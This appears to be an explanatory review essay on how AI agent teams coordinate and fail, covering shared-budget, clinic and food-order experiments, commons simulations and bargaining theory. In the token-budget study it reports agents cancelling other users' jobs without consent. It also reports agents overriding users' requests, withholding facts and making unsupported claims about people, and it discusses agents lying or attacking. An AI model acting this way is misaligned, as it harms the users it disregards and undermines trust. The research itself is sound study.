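The benchmark has faults that lower every score. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Relic* and excluded 183 of the 652 tasks. Some tests required things that the task descriptions didn't mention. For example, an option was "compress" in one task description but "compression" in the tests. Other descriptions allowed several behaviours, but the tests accepted only one.

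On the remaining 469 tasks, the GPT-5.5 results rose to 66% for one agent, 59% for equal partners and 74% for the team with a leader. The order stayed the same, so the faulty tests don't explain why equal partners did worse than one agent. But Du and colleagues were also testing their own system on the benchmark, and the exclusions helped that system. It was half a percentage point behind the team with a leader on 616 tasks before the exclusions, and almost five points ahead on the remaining 469.

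### Failures inside designed teams

The agents in CooperBench had equal roles and had to organise themselves. Many multi-agent systems instead give each agent a fixed role, such as planner, programmer or tester. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven such systems, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance.

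Six experts read 150 traces and noted what went wrong, without a preset list of failures. They identified 14 kinds of failure, a classification called MAST. Three annotators refined the definitions until their labels largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces. In a check against human labels, its kappa was 0.77.

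The percentages below come from the latest version of the study. They add up to about 100 across the 14 kinds of failure, so they appear to be shares of all failures found rather than of all runs.

| Category | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
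| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Withholding information made up 0.85% of the failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%. In CooperBench, by contrast, ignored plans and missing answers were common. The difference may be that agents in a designed team often receive each other's output as part of a fixed procedure, while the CooperBench agents had to work out who needed to know what.

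A task can fail when one agent withholds information that another needs. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and the two kept failing to log in.

The 32% figure for misalignment between agents probably overstates how much goes wrong between them. Over a third of the category consists of cases where an agent's reasoning leads to one action but it takes another, which can also happen when an agent works alone. The data also can't show how many failures were caused by using several agents, because every trace comes from a multi-agent system. The models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with some weaker ones, are also old by the standards of late 2026.

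Poor checking may be easier to fix than poor teamwork. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, simulates a software company whose agents review their own programs. It produced a chess program that compiled but had runtime bugs, because the reviewers never tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a step that checked the program against the task's overall aim raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points without changing the model.

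### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 used newer models and much larger groups. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each team worked for 12 hours and shared a forum and a code repository, and each agent had its own virtual machine.

Anthropic tracked the fraction of pull requests (proposals to add changes to the shared version of the code) that the team merged. A low fraction means that much of the work never reached the game. Anthropic also tracked code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files that the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote nine tenths of one file and one tenth of another would score 0.18.

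Teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, the Sonnet teams opened 876 pull requests and the Opus teams opened 980, but they closed only a small share of them. Many of the pull requests conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because they stayed out of each other's files, which left little that could conflict. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a substantial amount of shared code.

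Working separately helps agents avoid conflicts when a job divides neatly, but the parts of a game depend on each other. None of the teams made a good game. The games ran at speeds unsuited to people, and players couldn't understand the controls. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. A high merge rate meant that a team could combine its work, but the resulting game could still be bad.

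Searching for security flaws suits a group much better, because one agent's missed flaw doesn't spoil another agent's discovery. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. Running Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Independent agents, each told to search a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

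The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found three. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't looking. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. The group's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to choose where to search, and the experiment doesn't show how much the forum added. Working together plausibly helped somewhat, since members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods shared only 12 findings, so a company could gain from using both.

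### Ignored facts and believed lies

Agents can also fail to combine what they know in tasks that don't involve code. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but individual agents knew further facts, and all the facts together made the other option clearly better.

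Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guessing at random between two options would be right half the time, so for most models, discussion didn't overcome the misleading evidence that members held in common. Studies of people have found the same pattern, in which members don't mention a fact that only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree.

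Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that trusting other agents more readily isn't a safe remedy. An agent made a series of 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

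As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. The scouts were scripts, which could not adapt their lies as a deceptive agent could, so the experiment measured only whether a model detects contradictions.

A group of AI agents can go wrong by believing a member that lies or by ignoring the only member that holds a decisive fact. Making the agents more sceptical of lone dissenters helps with the first problem but worsens the second, and making them more trusting does the reverse. Agents have to judge each claim by the evidence and by the source's record.

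### How much of the loss comes from the software

A developer could object that these experiments measure the software around the models, including the tools, the instructions and how patches are merged, rather than the models themselves. Several results support this. CooperBench compared GPT-5.5 in two programs for running coding agents, using 50 of its tasks. One agent did about equally well in both (54% in Codex and 56% in mini-SWE-agent), while two equal partners succeeded 50% of the time in Codex and 42% in mini-SWE-agent. With so few tasks, that difference could be chance. In another comparison, also on 50 tasks, a team with a leader scored only two points higher than one agent, which could also be chance.

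Du and colleagues found a larger effect when they ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. One agent solved 26, two equal partners solved 13, and two equal partners using Relic, the researchers' own system, solved 28. Relic lets agents propose rules for working together and enforces the ones they adopt. It also requires the two agents to review, combine and approve one joint version before submitting it. The model and the division of features stayed the same, so the recovery must be due to Relic. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of making the agents combine their work before the final test.

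Switching from one common program to another isn't enough to prevent these failures. The study of colliding requests ran three open-weight models in both Claude Code and Codex. Across the six combinations of model and program, the average success rate fell from 60% for one agent to 19% for two that were unaware of each other, with a sharp drop in every combination. Unlike Relic, both programs left the agents' work separate until the end.

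How well agents coordinate also depends on the model. Anthropic gave every game-building team the same forum, repository and choice of prompts, but the older models merged less than half of their pull requests, while the newer ones merged most of theirs. Better software can spare agents from coordinating on their own, but some models need that help less than others.

Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of human developers CooperBench tasks under the same restrictions as the agents. The people solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved three out of ten. Partners who worked in separate workspaces and communicated by text message could therefore succeed if they used the messages to agree on what they were building.

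## What happens when each person's agent draws on the same resource

Two coding agents that build compatible features can both succeed. But when agents share a budget or a calendar that can't cover every request, someone has to go without. If each agent does its best for its own user, all the users can end up worse off.

### Two jobs and a budget for one

Suppose two researchers each leave an agent running a job overnight. Each job needs 100 million tokens, the researchers share a budget of 100 million, and an unfinished job is worthless. If both jobs run at the same speed, each has used 50 million tokens when the budget runs out, and neither finishes. In the table, a finished job is worth 1 to the agent's user.

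| | B runs its job | B stands down |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs its job** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **A stands down** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B stands down, A gets 1 by running and 0 by standing down. If B runs, A gets 0 either way. Running is therefore never worse for A than standing down, and the same is true for B, so two sensible agents can easily end up in the cell where both jobs fail. That cell is an equilibrium, even though each researcher would get a finished job every second night if they took turns.

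An even split is this wasteful only when the work can't be divided. If each job consisted of 100 separate tests using 1 million tokens each, the same split would let each researcher complete 50 tests. To divide a budget well, someone has to know how useful each job would be if only partly finished, and which jobs matter most.

Economists have mostly studied this kind of problem in resources that renew themselves. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, trace the theory to H. Scott Gordon, who showed in 1954 that boats competing in an unregulated fishery eliminate the gains the fishery could have provided. Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that some communities avoid this outcome through monitoring, graduated penalties and rules they set themselves.

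### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave language models this problem in a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

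If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80. The group must leave 50 of those to refill the lake, so each agent can take just 6 the following month. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, while the other four catch 16 each. If all five took 20, the lake would be empty after one month.

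Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed to preserve the shared resource, many of them in the first month. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across fishing and two similar tasks. Its success rate fell to 33.3% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined an established group. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. A prompt that asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did also helped.

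Later studies revised some of these findings. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely replicated the results but found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that agents using a model with only 14 billion parameters could fish sustainably. They also found that the prompt about everyone acting alike helped mainly because its numbers told agents how much they could safely take, and less because of its moral principle.

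Newer models can still exhaust a resource when it is scarce. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that replenishes itself. The agents couldn't communicate, and their only instruction was to keep their own supply running. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand didn't exceed the most the reserve could replenish in a round. When demand was 10% or 20% above that limit, all three drained the reserve and had less electricity later.

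Self-interest alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that agents that cared only about their own supply, and valued electricity in the next round at 95% of its value now, would have preserved the reserve even at the higher demand. The models behaved more like agents that care very little about the future.

Several variants of GovSim change who has power over the resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) has agents elect leaders, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize whatever remains. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents write binding rules as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, though this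 gain wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely voted for it. A starting reserve of 100 units raised survival to 27.5%.

### One coordinator or an agent for each user

In GovSim, a ton of fish is worth the same to everyone, but requests in an office differ in urgency, and an agent may know only what its own user wants. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this situation in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios in four environments.

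| Environment | Scenarios | What the users share | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 25 | An overnight budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of the finished jobs |
| Merge queue | 3 | One or two test servers before a software release | Value of the changes that make the release |
| Clinic | 24 | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked |
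| Group orders | 25 | A food order, restaurant reservation or trip for 4 to 16 people | One user's particular request honoured |

In each environment, Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could message one another in peer-to-peer teams but not in silent teams. The experiments used up to five models, usually with 20 or more runs per scenario. All the environments except the merge queue make up MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios.

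The requests competed but allowed a sensible compromise, unlike outright incompatible instructions. The users were simulated, mostly by scripts and sometimes by a Claude model. Language models helped write every scenario, and the researchers built a shortage into each one. The results therefore show how the arrangements compare under scarcity, but not how often agents in real offices run into such trouble.

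The next table gives average results for the two Claude models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, peer-to-peer | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group orders | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

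Silent teams managed just 7% and 2% on the token budget and rarely honoured the request in group orders. On the token budget, the coordinator beat the peer-to-peer team in all 22 scenarios with usable Opus 5 results, but in only 18 of 25 with Qwen3.8-max.

These scores measure how well the whole group did, while each team agent had instructions only from its own user.

### A budget that nobody manages

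In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, but their 92 jobs need 288 million. Nadia's 40 tests provide evidence for a product launch decision on Monday. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 tests are routine. Rosa has a large job in two stages and says Friday would be fine.

All the jobs start automatically and would take about 15 hours at their planned speed, together using around 320,000 tokens a minute. If nobody steps in, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, with 90 of the 92 jobs only about a third done. Doing nothing has the same result as the even split between two large jobs. A better plan would run all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which together need 99 million tokens. The researchers' messages contain enough information to work this out, but each agent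 in a team starts with only one of them.

Many agents never did anything about the shortage. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted on a job at least once, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored lower. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores were statistically associated with lower participation, later starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not account for the whole decline.

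Other agents did act, sometimes against other users' interests. The software let any agent cancel anyone's job, and the GPT and Qwen agents killed or reduced other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The higher scores make sense when every job would otherwise go unfinished, but they don't count the harm to a user whose agent never agreed to the cancellation.

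Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner's agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against human ones. Such a check would make the comparison between models more convincing, since the judge was a Claude model and the Claude agents did best.

Agents in the merge queue also failed to set priorities. Each worked for a person who wanted a repaired pull request in the release, but there wasn't enough time on the test servers for all four. In pairs of pull requests that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than a random order. The coordinator put the more valuable one first 97% to 100% of the time.

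### Facts that reach the wrong agent

In the clinic, each caller has an agent, and between 17 and 52 agents work on the same calendar. Because the calendar is full, an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. It must then find the routine patient a new time.

Each scenario comes in two versions. In one, the patient explains everything in a single call. Dennis Ashfold, for example, takes the blood thinner warfarin and says he has just started an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test today. In the other version of his scenario, there are two calls, and neither looks urgent alone. Dennis only asks to move next week's routine test, and over an hour later his daughter calls about her inhaler and mentions the antibiotic to a different agent.

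| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: peer-to-peer | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the loss from using separate agents appeared when the facts arrived in several calls. GPT-5.6-sol lost 4 percentage points when each patient explained everything at once and almost 36 when the facts were spread across calls. Opus 5 lost a similar amount either way, so missing information can't be the main cause of its loss.

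When facts were scattered and the agents missed a patient's deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 agents that missed a deadline most often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents usually offered something other than a booking, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

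Messaging didn't help much in the clinic. Silent teams did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and peer-to-peer teams in 69.5%. Silent agents could still see the shared calendar and patient notes. One possible reason for their advantage is that sending a message ended an agent's turn, so an agent that consulted a colleague first could leave its patient without a booking.

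Paliskara and colleagues had screened the clinic scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them. This screening makes it less likely that the tasks were too hard, but it may also favour the coordinator in the comparison.

### An order placed before the message arrives

The group orders test whether agents respect a request they might not expect. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food order with a limit of $92. Darius has celiac disease and loves an expensive gluten-free meal, but his notes ask the team not to spend the shared budget on it. He would rather have two gluten-free side dishes so the others can eat properly. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90.

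Darius's agent can pass this on, but the message may come too late. Suppose another agent created the order and is in the middle of a turn in which it checks the basket, adds food and places the order. The software delivers new messages only when a turn ends, so that agent receives the request from Darius's agent after the order has been placed, when nobody can change it.

The user's request often didn't reach the agent that placed the order in time. Across four models, the request had been sent to that agent in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it had entered the agent's context, the text the model can read, in only 47% to 67%. The group honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in that agent's context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't. Late delivery can't explain every failure, since agents also disregarded requests they had received.

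Agents overrode the user's request when changing the order, for example by removing something the user had asked for. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, and 519 times in one Sonnet 5 run. But agents often restored the request before checkout. With Opus 5, it was intact again in 45% of the runs that had an override.

In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, at least one agent also made a claim about another person that nothing in its available information supported. Opus 5 identified these claims and then tried to refute each one in a second pass, while a separate program confirmed that the quoted words were in the transcript. As with consent, nobody compared the model's judgments with those of people. The experiment didn't establish that either the overrides or the unsupported claims caused the group to fail.

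### Fixes that worked in one environment and failed in another

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which either controlled all the jobs or only advised the other agents. Both kinds improved results at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. With an added instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator, but the largest teams didn't.

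However, the lead had better instructions than the coordinator. The lead's brief included the warning that "an even split that finishes nothing helps nobody", while the coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone". That warning may explain some of the lead's advantage. A fairer test would give both agents the same brief.

Having a lead made the result worse in the hardest merge-queue scenario, which had a single test server. When the lead had no further guidance, the value of the release fell from 65% to 38% of the best plan's value for Opus 5, and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Advice similar to the token lead's didn't reliably help. In group orders, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference, probably because the lead could still place the order before reading its messages.

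The merge-queue agents did better when they were told exactly which pull requests mattered most. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 teams reached 97% of the best plan when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 teams reached only 67%, but rose to 95% when the owner of the last pull request on the list also had to stand down. This rule lowered Opus 5's result to 83%. The best results across both models, 95% and 96%, came from using a lead that knew the order and immediately dropped the last pull request. Each figure comes from only four or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

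In the clinic, better instructions alone raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The most effective set, which produced these results, told agents to make a same-day booking instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Both teams did better than their coordinators, but the coordinators never received these instructions. For Opus 5, two other sets of instructions worked about as well, and all three included the rule about same-day bookings. This fits the evidence that Opus 5 agents often had the facts but chose a later date.

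House rules against checking out too early or changing someone else's food without asking helped with group orders but weren't enough. The share of runs that honoured the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' rates. Over 90% of harmful edits to another user's items still came before that user's agent had sent any message.

Paliskara and colleagues got a larger improvement from a small software change that blocked checkout while the agent placing the order had unread messages. Rerunning the failed orders with this block recovered 73.1% of the Opus 5 failures and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 failures. Rerunning them without it recovered 45.5% and 30.3%, so the block added around 30 percentage points. Adding notes to each person's order and requiring their agent to approve it brought the recovery rates to 78.9% and 72.0%.

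These fixes supplied information, set priorities or stopped agents from acting at the wrong moment, and each worked only where it addressed the cause of the failure. None changed what the agents stood to gain, which a contract or a mediator might do.

### One agent for everyone

A coordinator avoids many of these problems because it has everyone's requests in one place, but it has to serve people who may disagree or keep secrets from one another. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 26 models and simulated users.

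In the first task, users gave the agent instructions, and instructions from users with higher authority took priority. GPT-5.6-Sol satisfied 94.2% of the requirements when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped further, from 86% to 62%. Any coordinator needs a rule like this for deciding whose wishes count most, and the model can't supply one if the organisation hasn't chosen it.

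In the second task, the agent guarded confidential information that only some users could see. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked it, but gave authorised users what they asked for only about 60% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 84% of the time, but its privacy score (100% means no leaks) fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. A single-question test would not have shown most of that decline.

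The third task was scheduling a meeting. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, and success fell as groups grew towards 20 people. Some agents announced a time that a participant had explicitly rejected. Yang and colleagues then let one organiser speak for everyone, without changing the participants' calendars or constraints. This raised the success rates of four models by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of separate people, even though a single agent did all the scheduling. Using a weaker model to play the users lowered success rates by 3 to 28 percentage points.

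Yang and colleagues didn't test separate agents on the same tasks, so their results can't show that separate agents would do better. Paliskara and colleagues compared separate agents with a coordinator on the same tasks, and the coordinator usually did better. But in the food-order example, the coordinator could read every coworker's notes on food and health. People from different companies, or even coworkers, might not allow that. Yang and colleagues recommend checks outside the model to control who can see what, since their agents didn't reliably enforce the limits in their prompts.

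Using a lead agent, as in the token-budget experiment, is one way to share less. Each user kept a separate agent, and the lead could see the list of jobs and whatever the other agents chose to tell it. Smaller teams did well with this arrangement, but their users had agreed to let the lead decide. Strangers whose agents meet on a booking site have no such agreement, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may not have a lead at all.

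## Why agents may fight when a deal would serve both better

Agents that meet without a lead can still bargain. Suppose the ticket company and a rival both rent time on the same group of servers, and each has an agent trying to reserve all of tomorrow's capacity. The agents can split it, or they can keep cancelling each other's reservations until one gives up. Fighting wastes work on both sides, and the agents could have agreed at the start to whatever division it ends in.

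In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that understand the damage war does don't settle beforehand. His model applies to software agents too, because it assumes only that each side compares what it expects from fighting with what it would get from a deal.

### The deals that beat a fight

Suppose the capacity is worth 1. If the agents fight, the winner takes everything, each wins half the time, and each loses 0.1 in wasted work. A fight is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each agent on average, so each does better with any split that gives it more than 0.4. Because the two shares add up to 1, every split that gives agent A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than a fight.

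In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting costs the agents c_A and c_B, both would accept any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Higher costs widen this range, while an advantage for one side only shifts it. For example, if both agents know that A would win with probability 0.8 and fighting costs each of them 0.1, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9.

Now suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B still believes the chances are even. A wants more than 0.7, but B will let it have at most 0.6, so no split satisfies both. The range disappears whenever A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the combined costs of fighting, here 0.2. If B's estimate is right, A could have had almost 0.6 but instead fights for an expected 0.4.

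### Facts that an agent can't credibly share

Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information would make the same estimate. If their estimates differ, one side must know something the other doesn't. For example, Agent A may know that its owner has bought a tool that makes reservations faster. But A would gain from B believing this even if it were false, so B has little reason to accept A's word.

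In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering" and gave the warning little weight. Providing proof can also put a side at a disadvantage. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew more about the two armies than Russia did, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

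Agents can fight even when they agree on the odds. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a fight over a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost A 0.1. A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 0.1 or 0.4, and considers both equally likely. A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B would accept a demand of 0.6 in either case, but would accept 0.9 only if its cost is 0.4. Otherwise it would fight, leaving A with an expected 0.4. Demanding 0.9 is worth (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 to A on average, so A does better by accepting a 50% chance of a fight than by demanding 0.6. B could say that its cost is low, but A would have no reason to believe it, because B would say the same if its cost were high.

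An announcement is informative if it requires a sacrifice that a weaker side wouldn't make. States mobilise troops for this reason, though mobilising can itself bring war closer. A software agent might put down a deposit that it loses if it backs out.

### Promises that one side would break

A deal can also fail when neither side has secrets. Suppose the agent that strikes first, by changing the password to the servers, wins 70% of the time. After subtracting the 0.1 lost in fighting, striking first is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Each agent therefore needs at least 0.6 to leave the other alone, which adds up to 1.2 when there is only 1 to share. Both would prefer an even split to a fight, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that this advantage often rules out every deal between states. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes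 other obstacles harder to overcome.

A future change in strength creates a similar problem. Suppose the agents share the servers every day, the winner of a fight keeps them for good, and each agent values tomorrow's capacity at 90% of today's. Permanent control is then worth 10. Today A would win a fight with probability 0.5, but tomorrow its owner will give it a better model, which will raise the probability to 0.8 from then on.

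By Fearon's formula, A will be able to demand 0.81 a day starting tomorrow. Even if A hands over everything today, B can expect only 1 today and 0.19 on each later day, worth 2.71 in total. Fighting today is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to B, so B fights. Both agents would do better with an even split every day, worth 5 to each, but A can't commit to it. A might avoid the fight by giving up its new advantage, for instance by arranging the same upgrade for B.

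This problem may be worse for software agents than for states. An owner can replace an agent's model or instructions overnight, and the new version may not keep a promise that the old one would have kept.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Two agents can't split a web address or the last place in a software release. If one of them must get everything, there may be no division that both prefer to a fight. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than those based on secrets or broken promises, because opponents can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

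In the server example, a coin toss is worth 0.5 to each agent, compared with 0.4 for a fight. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing by accepting the result and 0.4 by fighting, so someone has to enforce the result. Taking turns needs a similar guarantee, and an agent created for one task may no longer be running when its turn comes.

### Disagreement over what is fair

Even agents that could keep any deal still have to choose one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game in which two agents benefit only if they choose the same plan:

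| | B chooses plan 1 | B chooses plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses plan 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses plan 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Maximising the total payoff favours Plan 1, which yields 5 rather than 4. Maximising the worse-off agent's payoff favours Plan 2, which gives that agent 2 rather than 1. A third principle, maximising the product of the two payoffs, favours tossing a coin between the plans, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either plan alone. Each principle treats the agents impartially, but if one agent follows the first and the other follows the second, both get nothing.

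Stastny and colleagues trained simple agents separately and then paired them. The agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In games like the one in the table, they did somewhat worse if they had trained on the same principle of fairness and much worse if they had trained on different ones. In a related grid game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer outcome for cheating and punished it.

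Agents performed better when they had a list of acceptable principles and could switch to another on the list if their partner was following it. Coordination then failed only between agents whose lists had nothing in common. The drawback is that an agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one is used by a partner that won't switch. These agents also knew each other's payoffs, which agents from different companies usually wouldn't.

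### When both sides commit first

If stubborn agents get better deals, each owner has a reason to make its agent stubborn. Suppose an agent in the server example can commit to fighting unless it gets at least 0.55.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| **A commits to 0.55** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.40 |

If A commits first and B knows it, B accepts 0.45 because a fight is worth only 0.40. If each commits before learning that the other has, their demands add up to 1.10 and they have to fight. This can happen without threats, when two owners each write "never accept less than 55%" into their agents' instructions before the agents meet. Each instruction makes sense if the other agent is flexible.

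### Whether showing the code would help

Unlike a government, a software agent could show its opponent the program that makes its decisions. In principle, this could prove that the agent will keep a promise or carry out a threat. But the opponent would need assurance that the agent is running that program and that its owner won't replace it.

The opponent would also have to predict the agent's behaviour from its program. This is easy for a short script that accepts any split above 0.45, but a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read its negotiating behaviour from them. Running a copy gives some evidence, but the copy may answer differently each time.

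Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this variation by asking eight models for advice in simulated nuclear policy decisions, putting each question to each model five times. In crises where the model had to decide how far to escalate, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers shuffled the answer options and used a setting that allows random variation, so an agent with fixed settings might be more predictable.

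Code also leaves out many facts that matter in bargaining, such as how much money the agent's owner has. The owner may not want to disclose everything, because an opponent that knows the agent's lowest acceptable share can offer exactly that.

A promise is binding only if someone or something that neither side can overrule enforces it. The company that runs the servers could enforce an even split by capping each agent's use, which would remove the advantage of striking first and protect B from A's later upgrade. It could also enforce the result of a coin toss. But it couldn't tell the agents which split is fair, and a tool that binds agents to their promises can also bind them to incompatible demands.

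### Language models with the option to attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how language models behave when they can't make binding promises. In each round, every agent either attacked or did nothing. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for an agent was attacking alone, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being the only one not to attack. The game ended at the first attack, so a victim could never retaliate.

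Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played against copies of themselves 20 times in every version of the game.

| Version of the game | Games with an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

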